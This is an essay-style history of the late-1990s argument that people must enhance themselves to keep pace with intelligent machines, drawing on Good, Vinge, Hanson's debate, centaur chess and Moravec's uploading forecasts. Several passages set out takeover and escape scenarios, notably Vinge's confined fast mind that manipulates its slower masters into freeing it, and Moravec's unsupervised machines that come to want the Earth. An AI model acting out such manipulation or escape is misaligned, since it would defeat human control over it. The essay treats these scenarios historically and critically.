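# Human enhancement as an answer to intelligent machines: the transhumanist argument of the late 1990s and its influence

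## The argument that people must be enhanced to keep up with machines

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human abilities above the normal range, rather than to restore abilities lost to illness or injury. People have wanted it for many reasons, including longer life and better health. In the 1990s a handful of scientists and futurists added a more urgent one. Their claim, the enhancement argument, was that machines would soon surpass people in intelligence, and that people who did not enhance themselves would be displaced and lose control of their own future. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote the main statements of the period, though they disagreed about what enhancement could achieve and even about whether displacement would be a misfortune.

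### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Machines will surpass human intelligence within decades.
2. Where two parties differ greatly in intelligence, the more intelligent one ends up deciding what happens.
3. Nobody can stop the development of such machines, and nobody can reliably keep them subordinate once they exist.
4. Technology can raise human ability fast enough, and far enough, to keep people level with the machines.
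5. Therefore people should enhance themselves.

Someone who accepts the forecast about machines, and agrees that nobody can stop or govern them, has a reason for alarm but not yet a reason to enhance people. The argument also needs its fourth step, the claim that enhancement would work. But the faster machines improve, the more an enhancement has to deliver, so evidence for the first step, the forecast, tends to count against the fourth.

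The argument also assumes, usually without saying so, that enhanced people would still share the interests of ordinary people. If they did not, enhancement would merely replace one superior party with another. The assumption has some support, since an enhanced person would start out with human memories, friends and loyalties, whereas a machine would start with whatever its builders managed to put into it. But leading advocates of enhancement have not treated human nature as something to preserve. The philosopher Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, denies that it has any claim on our allegiance and looks forward to people becoming something "no longer accurately described as human". Another philosopher of the movement, Nick Bostrom (1998), at first wanted mainly to make people aware of the possibilities in *What is Transhumanism?*, but in a 2001 postscript he granted that people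 who feared losing what they most value in the pursuit of "improvements" had a legitimate concern. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, reports that three critics, the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, proposed making inheritable genetic modification of humans a crime against humanity, partly because of how a new "posthuman" species would be likely to regard the old one.

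### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The forecast about machines is older than the 1990s. Its classic form comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century.

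The argument for an intelligence explosion is incomplete, because a machine that can design a slightly better machine sets off an explosion only if the next improvement is not much harder to find than the last. If the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, the improvements slow down.

Good wanted people to build the machine early and have it solve their problems, and he did not think they would need to compete with it. He saw from the start that this depended on the machine's purpose. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers often quote Good's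 remark that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat also found an autobiographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read it out. In the note, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He had come to accept most of what the enhancement argument assumes about machines. But the passage Barrat quotes, in which Good calls us lemmings, does not propose improving people.

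### Computing and AI in the 1990s

Vinge and the others revived Good's forecast even though artificial intelligence then had low standing as a field. The historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how companies and governments poured money in the 1980s into expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. Buyers then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the systems meant to replace experts. The computer maker DEC, whose expert systems were the most publicised, had 59 technical staff looking after them by 1989. The market and the funding collapsed. Haigh's later column in the same magazine, *Between the Booms*, notes that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached bottom only around 1999. Rodney Brooks, who took over the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts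 Institute of Technology in 1997, complained that nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence. Neural networks, the approach Good had bet on in 1965, were making a modest comeback but stayed marginal until the 2010s.

So the forecasters pointed to hardware, because they could not point to a run of successes in AI. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, used a handful of data points in 1965 to project a doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1965*. The figure of 18 months, which many writers of the 1990s used, came from Dave House of Intel. "I never said 18 months," Moore told the Los Angeles Times in *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015). Mollick (2006) shows that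 business and technical publications also described the law as a doubling of chip performance, whereas Moore had counted components.

The choice of doubling period makes a large difference over the time these forecasts covered. Doubling every 18 months for thirty years gives 20 doublings, or growth of about a million times. Doubling every two years gives growth of about 33,000 times, which is 32 times less. Both numbers are enormous, but they don't measure intelligence. More transistors let a program run faster or handle more data, but someone still has to work out how to write the program.

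In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. It won by 3.5 points to 2.5, examining some 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Kasparov had won their previous match, in February 1996. The computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer and Aske Plaat write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that in the fifteen months between the matches, IBM doubled the machine's speed and employed a grandmaster full-time to test it and improve its knowledge of chess. Kasparov, meanwhile, studied, played superbly against human opponents and raised his rating to the highest level of his life. For anyone inclined to the enhancement argument, the match illustrated the problem, because Kasparov had improved and still lost.

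It was a model of little else. Deep Blue only played chess, and people had built it, tuned it and decided when it would play. Schaeffer and Plaat called the result a milestone in computing but thought it minor compared with the real-world problems that AI researchers were trying to solve, and they blamed the press for creating "the false image of a technological monster". *Newsweek* had put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". In the online magazine *Slate*, the journalist William Saletan (1997) sorted the public reactions and found that the crudest, that computers are conquering us, was also the most common.

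The match was also an early mass event on the web. IBM showed the moves live on its site, which drew four million visitors by Saletan's count, and History of Information's *Kasparov Loses to Deep Blue* calls it the record "Net event" of its day. The spread of the internet gave people daily experience of fast technical change and let enthusiasts for uncommon ideas find one another.

### Where transhumanism came from

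Many of those enthusiasts were transhumanists. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human life, body and mind. The word comes from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in a 1957 essay according to More and in a 1927 book according to Bostrom. Huxley meant that humanity could transcend itself by realising new possibilities of its own nature, and he built no movement around the idea. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology traces the idea from Huxley through Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who proposed freezing the dead for later revival, to the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030. According to the encyclopedia, Ettinger wrote that humanity must choose transhumanism or fall behind, and transhumanists have repeated that call ever since.

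The modern movement began with More. He and Tom Bell, who wrote under the name Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. In 1990 More defined transhumanism as a philosophy that seeks to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. His followers called themselves Extropians, after a word coined as the opposite of entropy. Many people first met transhumanist ideas on the Extropians' email list, which opened in 1991. Its members argued at length over the risks as well as the promises. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to make the subject more academically respectable.

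Transhumanism and the enhancement argument overlap, but a person can hold either without the other. Most transhumanists wanted longer lives and better minds for their own sake, whatever machines might do. Bostrom's *What is Transhumanism?* lists superintelligence (an intellect that outclasses the best human brains in practically every field) as one prospect among many, alongside space colonies and the end of ageing. The new danger it describes in discussing the extinction of intelligent life is nanotechnology used by terrorists. It does not present enhancement as a defence against machines.

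### Three routes, and the alternatives to them

One of the three main technical routes that advocates of enhancement had in mind was the brain-computer interface, a device that carries signals between the nervous system and a computer. Electrodes pick up the activity of nerve cells for the computer to interpret, and the computer can also stimulate the nerves. Advocates hoped that people might one day use a machine's memory and powers of calculation as directly as their own. In 1998 Bostrom described the work as still in its early stages. Even a very good interface would leave much of the thinking to the biological brain, which would run no faster than before. Vinge's 1993 proposal to amplify human intelligence through computers and networks was related but broader, and did not require surgery.

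Genetic change works on the brain itself. Parents can select among embryos by testing their genes, and researchers hoped to alter genes directly, either in embryos or, by gene therapy, in living people. This route is the closest to ordinary medicine, but it is a slow way to keep up with machines because a child with improved genes must still grow up.

Uploading, the third route, means copying or transferring the working of a person's brain into a computer. In Bostrom's description, one first scans a particular brain in sufficient detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and feeding them to automatic microscopes. One then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, one runs the whole structure on a powerful computer where, if all has gone well, the original mind continues with its memory and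 personality intact. Unlike a mind enhanced by implants or genes, an uploaded mind would run faster whenever the hardware did. Uploading is therefore the only one of the three routes that could in principle keep pace with the machines as they improved, though it was also by far the most speculative.

The alternatives to enhancement all disputed the claim that nobody can stop the machines or keep them subordinate. One was relinquishment, or giving up the technology, which the computer scientist Bill Joy urged in 2000. According to More, even risk-minded transhumanists rejected this because they believed that attempts to block progress would only increase the danger. Another was confinement, which would let the machine answer questions but give it no other means of acting on the world. But the machine is useful only if people act on its answers, and a much cleverer machine might use those answers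 to steer them. The third was Good's answer from 1959, to build machines whose aim is to serve people. If that is possible, a difference in intelligence need not be a threat, and there is no case for enhancement as self-defence. Otherwise, enhancement has to arrive before the machines do.

### Three questions for every proposal

Suppose that the ability of machines follows their hardware and doubles every 18 months, the sort of assumption the forecasters favoured. A one-off enhancement that multiplies a person's ability by *g* then keeps that person level with the machines for 1.5 × log₂ *g* years. Doubling someone's ability keeps them level for a year and a half, and a hundredfold gain, far beyond anything a drug or an implant has given anyone, does so for about ten years. Machines would improve some ten-thousandfold in the twenty years a genetically improved child needs to reach adulthood.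 On these assumptions no single improvement is enough, and a proposal has to show how the gains would go on compounding.

Uploading immediately raises the question of whether the person survives, since a scan by slicing destroys the brain. Implants and gene therapy raise it only in extreme forms. Most transhumanists answer with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by the material that carries it. More describes someone whose neurons are replaced one by one with synthetic parts that do the same work, and suggests that the same mind and personality might persist throughout. But a scan need not be gradual. If it left the original brain unharmed, both the biological person and the copy could claim the same identity, and the biological one would have gained nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that transhumanists disagree about whether the original person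 survives. The question matters a great deal to the enhancement argument because, if uploading kills people and leaves faithful copies to run the world, it is doubtful that it has rescued them.

Bostrom describes the transhumanist agenda as making enhancements safely available to everybody, and the sociologist James Hughes wanted governments to ensure that they reached more than a wealthy or technically adept elite. The early Extropians, who were libertarians, gave the state no such role. If only a minority can afford enhancement, everyone else will live alongside machines and enhanced people more intelligent than themselves, and will depend on the goodwill of both for their safety.

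## Vernor Vinge's proposal to amplify human intelligence, 1993

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had been giving talks about superhuman intelligence since the 1980s. He wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He called this event the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

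Vinge saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it and become "awake". Large networks might wake up together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user could fairly be called superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Three of the four routes involve people, so Vinge treats enhancement as one of the causes of the Singularity as well as a possible way of surviving it.

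Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The thirty years in Vinge's headline prediction ended in 2023, but his later date of 2030 has not yet passed.

Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and therefore thought that intelligent machines would arrive only once computers were substantially more powerful than the brain. But nobody knew how powerful the brain was. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while the majority accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years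 away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubles every 18 months, it closes the first gap in 15 years and the last in about 50, so disagreement about the brain alone spread the date of parity from 2007 to 2042. Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, there might never be a Singularity, because designers would fail to automate their increasingly complex work and hardware performance would level off first.

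### Prevention, confinement and rules

Vinge thought competition made the Singularity impossible to prevent. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so whoever forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". This is a good argument against a ban by one country. It works against a ban that all countries adopt and can verify only if some of them would cheat successfully, and Vinge's only support for that claim was the general competitiveness of human beings.

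Even if superhuman machines were inevitable, people might still be able to control them. Vinge took this view from Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous. Drexler agreed that such machines would be available soon and that they threatened the human position. But in Vinge's account, he argued that people could confine them physically or bind them with rules, then examine their results and use them safely.

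Vinge used a thought experiment to argue that confining a superhuman machine would be impractical. He imagined a person shut in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would last about 2,700 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that in that time the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally win the prisoner's freedom. He called this kind of mind, equivalent to a human's but running at high speed, weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would require a different kind of mind, since more thinking time alone would not be enough. He suggested that a dog's mind would not arrive at human insights even after a thousand years of thinking.

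The prisoner in the thought experiment has 2,700 years to think but receives only one day's worth of messages in that time. Its masters can check a mathematical proof line by line, however fast its author thinks, but they can hardly test a plan for running an economy without trying it. Drexler's idea of examining the results is therefore much more promising for some uses than for others, and competition would push people towards the uses where results are hard to check.

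Vinge again cited competition in objecting to built-in rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that people would build the more dangerous kind to win. He did not show that safety must reduce ability so much, and he said little about Good's hope of giving the machine the right aim from the start. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, but rabbits did not design humans, whereas a machine's designers have some influence over its goals.

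Vinge himself partly agreed. He wrote that people would set off the Singularity and had some freedom to choose its initial conditions.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge wanted people to consider initial conditions in which superhuman intelligence grows out of human intelligence. He called this approach intelligence amplification (IA), which meant using computers, networks and interfaces to raise people's effective intelligence rather than building separate thinking machines. He thought IA was very likely much easier to achieve than AI because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". IA researchers can rely on the brain for most of what AI researchers have to understand and build, and need only supply what it lacks. Thousands of people were already doing this without thinking of it in those terms. Vinge wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation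 could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence.

That argument applies to the start of the race. A person working with a computer begins ahead of the computer alone because the person has abilities that nobody can yet program. This advantage shrinks each time programmers learn to reproduce one of those abilities.

Most of the projects on Vinge's list were ordinary computer science. He wanted displays that would let people use their intuition to guide a hill-climbing program, which searches for a solution by making small improvements. He also wanted artists to combine their skills with the capabilities of graphics programs, chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and users to be able to reach the network without sitting at a desk. He thought decision support systems should take guidance from users as well as give it. He suggested treating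 a group of people on a local network as a "combination organism". He expected most from the internet, which he thought might bring on the Singularity before anything else on the list.

Vinge also discussed direct connections to the nervous system. He thought a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. The electrodes might not need precise placement, because the brain could learn to use whichever neurons they reached. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require knowing the fine structure of the visual system and placing "an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision".

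These figures show that a channel that restores a lost ability may add little for a healthy person. At five bits a letter, 100 bits per second is about 200 words a minute. That would transform the life of someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person can already read at about that speed. The optic nerve is ten thousand times faster, but healthy people are already using it to see. Vinge recognised that adding a new fast channel to the existing ones would be "vastly more intractable", and suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming. He proposed experiments on animal embryos and expected no success in the first years. In people, implanting electrodes that early would be as slow a route as genetic enhancement.

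### Vinge's doubts about his own proposal

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be a clearly safer approach to the Singularity. By the end of his discussion, he was sure only that people should consider his proposals and that these might give them more options. He found some of the proposals frightening. One of his informal readers had pointed out that IA for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge made the remark as his own in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly different version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter.

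Vinge also worried that millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, and that an amplified person would keep that inclination. He thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". An enhanced person would therefore start out with human rivalries as well as human loyalties. But building a mind from scratch looks no safer on Vinge's own premises, because if competition favours the most capable machines over the safest ones, the builders will be under pressure to make theirs win.

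In the best outcome Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors and treat those who remained unenhanced kindly, perhaps letting them appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. But a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself like a tape loop. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling such a mind, once it had grown great enough, could have with the soul it had originally been. Enhancing a person enough to keep up with the machines may therefore turn that person into someone else.

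Twelve years later, in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) still found IA attractive, though for a more modest purpose. Even if it did not slow the approach to the runaway, it might let researchers keep up with events and so give people some thoughtful control over them. He credited the worry about evolutionary baggage to his friend Mike Gannis, who had joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge suggested two precautions. Governments should encourage public research on IA, since nobody could ban secret military research on it. As many people as possible should benefit, because humanity as a whole was already a "greater-than-human source of wisdom".

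### The comments that Robin Hanson collected

By 1998 people had discussed the Singularity in thousands of conversations, but the economist Robin Hanson thought that hardly any had examined it critically. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and in September anyone could join two weeks of debate on the Extropians' email list. Drexler, Good and Moravec were invited but did not comment. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted part of the exchange under the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

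In his own comment, Hanson attacked the idea of a runaway. Suppose that a machine needs a year to make itself 1 per cent smarter, that the task never gets harder, and that each gain speeds up the next. The steps take 1, 1/1.01, 1/1.01² years and so on, which add up to 101 years, at the end of which the machine is infinitely intelligent. But if each step is also 1 per cent harder than the one before, every step takes a full year and intelligence grows by only 1 per cent a year, without an explosion. Hanson expected the difficulty to rise because people make the easiest improvements first. His best evidence was a case of IA. For decades computers had been making engineers "smarter", but Moore's law had not accelerated, because the engineers' design problems had also become harder.

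Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of people and machines, which is close to what Vinge had proposed. But he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a very fast mind would still have to wait for experimental results, find money and work with slower people and organisations.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, considered whether a small group could pull far ahead of everyone else. The first people to use a powerful technology gain an advantage that helps them get the next one early, which is how Vinge's sinister elite might arise. But technologies were spreading faster than they used to. Swedes still called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because at first only the rich had one, but a sizeable part of the population now did. Sandberg also doubted that a small group would have enough specialists to lead in every field.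 In his analysis, the danger of an elite depends on whether new enhancements arrive faster than old ones spread.

Others objected to the claim that the world after the Singularity was unknowable. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about it, nobody would have any reason to try to steer towards a good version. He thought that the values of the people who built the first superintelligence would largely determine what followed. The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superior machines would take over, since humans and bacteria both arguably dominate the Earth while needing somewhat different things from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI, did not share the aim of protecting humanity's position, and wrote that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with them.

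In his replies Vinge retreated somewhat, now claiming only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the list, was mostly satisfied with that and turned the argument to timing. Vinge still thought the transition would be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". He most feared an arms race in which two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, took increasing risks in the final hours.

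Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness then adds the same fixed amount to that of software, so exponential progress in chips produces only steady progress in programs. Vinge did not assert that this was true. If it were, keeping up with machines through human enhancement would be far easier, because people would need only steady gains.

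### Chess as a test of human and computer teams

Vinge's proposal to admit human and computer teams to chess tournaments is the easiest of his proposals to judge, because every game has a score. Programs in 1993 could already beat almost all human players, and he wondered how a person might use that power "to get something even better". Kasparov tried it in June 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He played six games of what he called Advanced Chess against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer beside each player. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he wanted to create the highest level of chess ever played by combining the best of man and machine. The match ended 3–3. In a passage quoted on the blog Teeming Multitudes (2010), Kasparov says that the machine had nullified his advantage in calculating tactics.

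From 2005 a series of online "freestyle" tournaments let people enter with any combination of players and machines. Teams of humans and computers came to be known as centaurs. According to Kasparov, a strong human player with a relatively weak laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer like Deep Blue. The surprise winners, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), were two American amateurs with modest ratings of 1685 and 1398, who used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* summarises Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process is superior to a strong player with a machine and a worse one. This was the kind of result Vinge had hoped for, and it suggested that working well with a computer was a separate skill.

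The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later measured the quality of the play. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers on their own, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's preferred moves, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. These results suggest that freestyle players found the best move more often but made larger errors when they missed it, which would be expected if people sometimes overruled good computer moves.

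By 2014 the human contribution had become small. Thirty entrants played in that year's Freestyle Battle, and the tournament's director published the interim scores. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, the centaurs had won 24 games against unaided programs, lost 13 and drawn 59. That is a score of 56 per cent, equal to a lead of about 40 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. This slightly overstates the centaurs' strength, because they had White, and so the first move, more often than the programs did. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. Against one privately developed program running on powerful hardware, they had no advantage, with 4 wins each and 22 draws.

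Three years later, in the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, a program finished first and the best centaur (a human-machine team) came third. One tournament doesn't settle whether programs had overtaken centaurs, especially when entrants' hardware differs so much, but there have been few comparable ones. The freestyle player who writes as Ozymandias (2019) counts only three sponsored events worth mentioning in the previous decade. Centaurs therefore stayed ahead of programs for at most about twenty years, from Kasparov's defeat in 1997 to the 2017 tournament.

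A human partner can improve on a chess program by directing what it analyses or by overruling its choice of move. Overruling helps only if the person gains more by correcting mistakes than they lose by rejecting good moves. As programs get better, they make fewer mistakes, and the person becomes less able to tell a mistake from a good move that is hard to understand. Chess may also have a limit beyond which play cannot improve. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a partner can add little to a nearly perfect program. There is more scope for improvement in work without such a limit, but the partner's judgement still has to be better than the machine's on some part of it.

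Some chess players dispute that the human has become useless. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes opening research in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, as a collaboration between person and program. The original lesson also survives in popular accounts such as the Internet Chess Club's (2025), which presents the León match as an attempt to prove that the strongest combination is "a human guiding a computer" and calls this a profound insight.

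Chess programs now play at about 3600 on the Elo scale, more than 700 points above the best humans, according to *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026). In a discussion below the article, Friedel passes on one expert's estimate that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games. A person that far behind has little chance of knowing when to overrule the program. In the interview Friedel quotes, Kasparov calls the machine "an amplifier" of both good and bad, and says the danger comes from the people who use it.

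## Hans Moravec's forecast of robot successors and mind uploading, 1988 to 1999

Vinge hoped people could stay ahead by working more and more closely with computers. Hans Moravec, who helped set up the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the biological brain itself was the obstacle. He expected robots to succeed people as children succeed their parents, and he welcomed the prospect. He thought anyone who wanted to keep up with the robots would have to transfer their mind from the brain to a computer.

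Moravec made this case in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot*, published around the start of 1999. He came to it from practical work. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile for *Wired*, Moravec said he had spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. Platt reports that by 1979 the robot succeeded three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet. Moravec concluded that seeing and moving, which animals had been perfecting for hundreds of millions of years, were much harder to program than reasoning.

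### From the retina to the brain

To predict when machines would match people, Moravec needed a figure for the computing power of the brain. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, calculates as follows:

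1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million reports a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to produce one such report. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

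The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. The brain has 100,000 times the volume of the retina but only about 1,000 times as many neurons, because retinal neurons are unusually small. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave a tenth of his later figure; scaling by neurons alone would have given a hundredth. Yet if computer power doubles every year, as Moravec believed it was doing in the late 1990s, a hundredfold error moves the forecast date by less than seven years. The greater risk is that the rest of the brain works so differently from the retina that neither volume nor the number of neurons is a guide.

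Moravec saw Deep Blue's match against Kasparov as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated the machine's chess chips at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he gave no independent reason for that fraction. If he had guessed a three-thousandth, the same match would have supported an estimate a hundred times higher.

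Moravec's estimate also suggests that hardware for a machine that rivals human beings would arrive before hardware for an uploaded person. 100 million MIPS divided among 100 billion neurons is 1,000 instructions a second for each, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. A copy of a particular person would presumably have to start from that person's own neurons, and so need a more powerful computer.

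### The timetable

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, before 2030. Individual AI programs could use about 500 MIPS in 1998, which left a 200,000-fold gap, or nearly 18 doublings. Doubling every year would close it by 2016, and doubling every two years would close it by 2033. His forecast was good, since Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though only on work that divides into many parallel parts.

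Moravec's previous forecasts had been much too early. In 1978, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* concluded that engineers could close the gap, then about a millionfold, between computers and nervous systems in ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he had imagined an Apollo-scale project linking a million cheap processors, but nobody funded it. By his account, AI researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because budgets per machine fell as fast as the price of computing.

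Moravec blamed this stall for the disappointing record of AI. His own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas, joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Robin Hanson questioned the same claim in the published commentary on the 1998 paper, asking whether it would follow that funders should buy supercomputers for a few researchers and fire all the rest (Hanson and Moravec 1998). The later success of neural networks mostly supports Moravec, since researchers had known the basic method for decades before they had chips fast enough to exploit it.

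For the software, Moravec planned to retrace the evolution of animals. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, sets out four generations of "universal robots", which would run programs for physical tasks as personal computers run programs for office work:

| Decade | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
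| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

The robots soon fell behind schedule. By 2000, in *Robots*, Moravec had moved the universal robot with a lizard's mind to about 2020, and it had not arrived by then either. Events also happened in a different order than he expected. In the 1998 paper he compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. But from late 2022 millions of people were holding fluent conversations with programs that had no body.

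### Heirs, pensioners and exiles

In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) calls intelligent machines "children of our minds". He accepts that they might quickly displace people from existence. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he advises people to help the machines in every way possible, then step aside once they themselves have nothing left to offer.

Moravec thought people could arrange a comfortable retirement first. Robots would run the companies, governments would tax them, and everyone would draw a pension from birth. Only people could vote, and they would use their votes to have laws built into the companies' software. This arrangement is close to Good's idea of giving machines the aim of serving human beings, and Moravec expected it to work for a time. But he told Platt that a company might go bankrupt and leave its research station in space unsupervised, producing "self-sustaining,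 superintelligent wildlife". Such machines would compete, improve themselves and eventually want the Earth, and he didn't think humanity would last long after that.

Moravec thought that ordinary people would need protection from enhanced people, whereas advocates of enhancement usually assume that enhanced people would protect everyone else. In his 1994 essay he reasoned that robots would have built-in laws, but that a person who became a robot would not, and might damage the planet deliberately or by accident. Anyone who wanted to go beyond broad human limits would therefore have to give up their pension, their vote and their legal status as a human being, and leave Earth with a severance payment. If they left too late, minds already established in space might eat them for their materials and useful thoughts.

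Moravec's description of the machines as children does not establish how they would treat humans. He expected natural selection to shape them in the long run, and hoped they would stay decent because beings that live forever benefit from a good reputation. A concern for reputation would give them a reason to deal fairly with one another, but a much weaker reason to do so with people who have nothing to trade.

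### The surgeon's procedure

Moravec did not want to spend his own life in retirement, and in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) he had already offered uploading as his answer to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken" by machines. *Mind Children* then explained why less drastic measures would fail. Genetic engineers might design better brains, but neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while the computer components of the 1980s already switched billions of times. An engineered superhuman would therefore be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Moving the brain into a robot body would overcome most physical limits but leave the person no cleverer.

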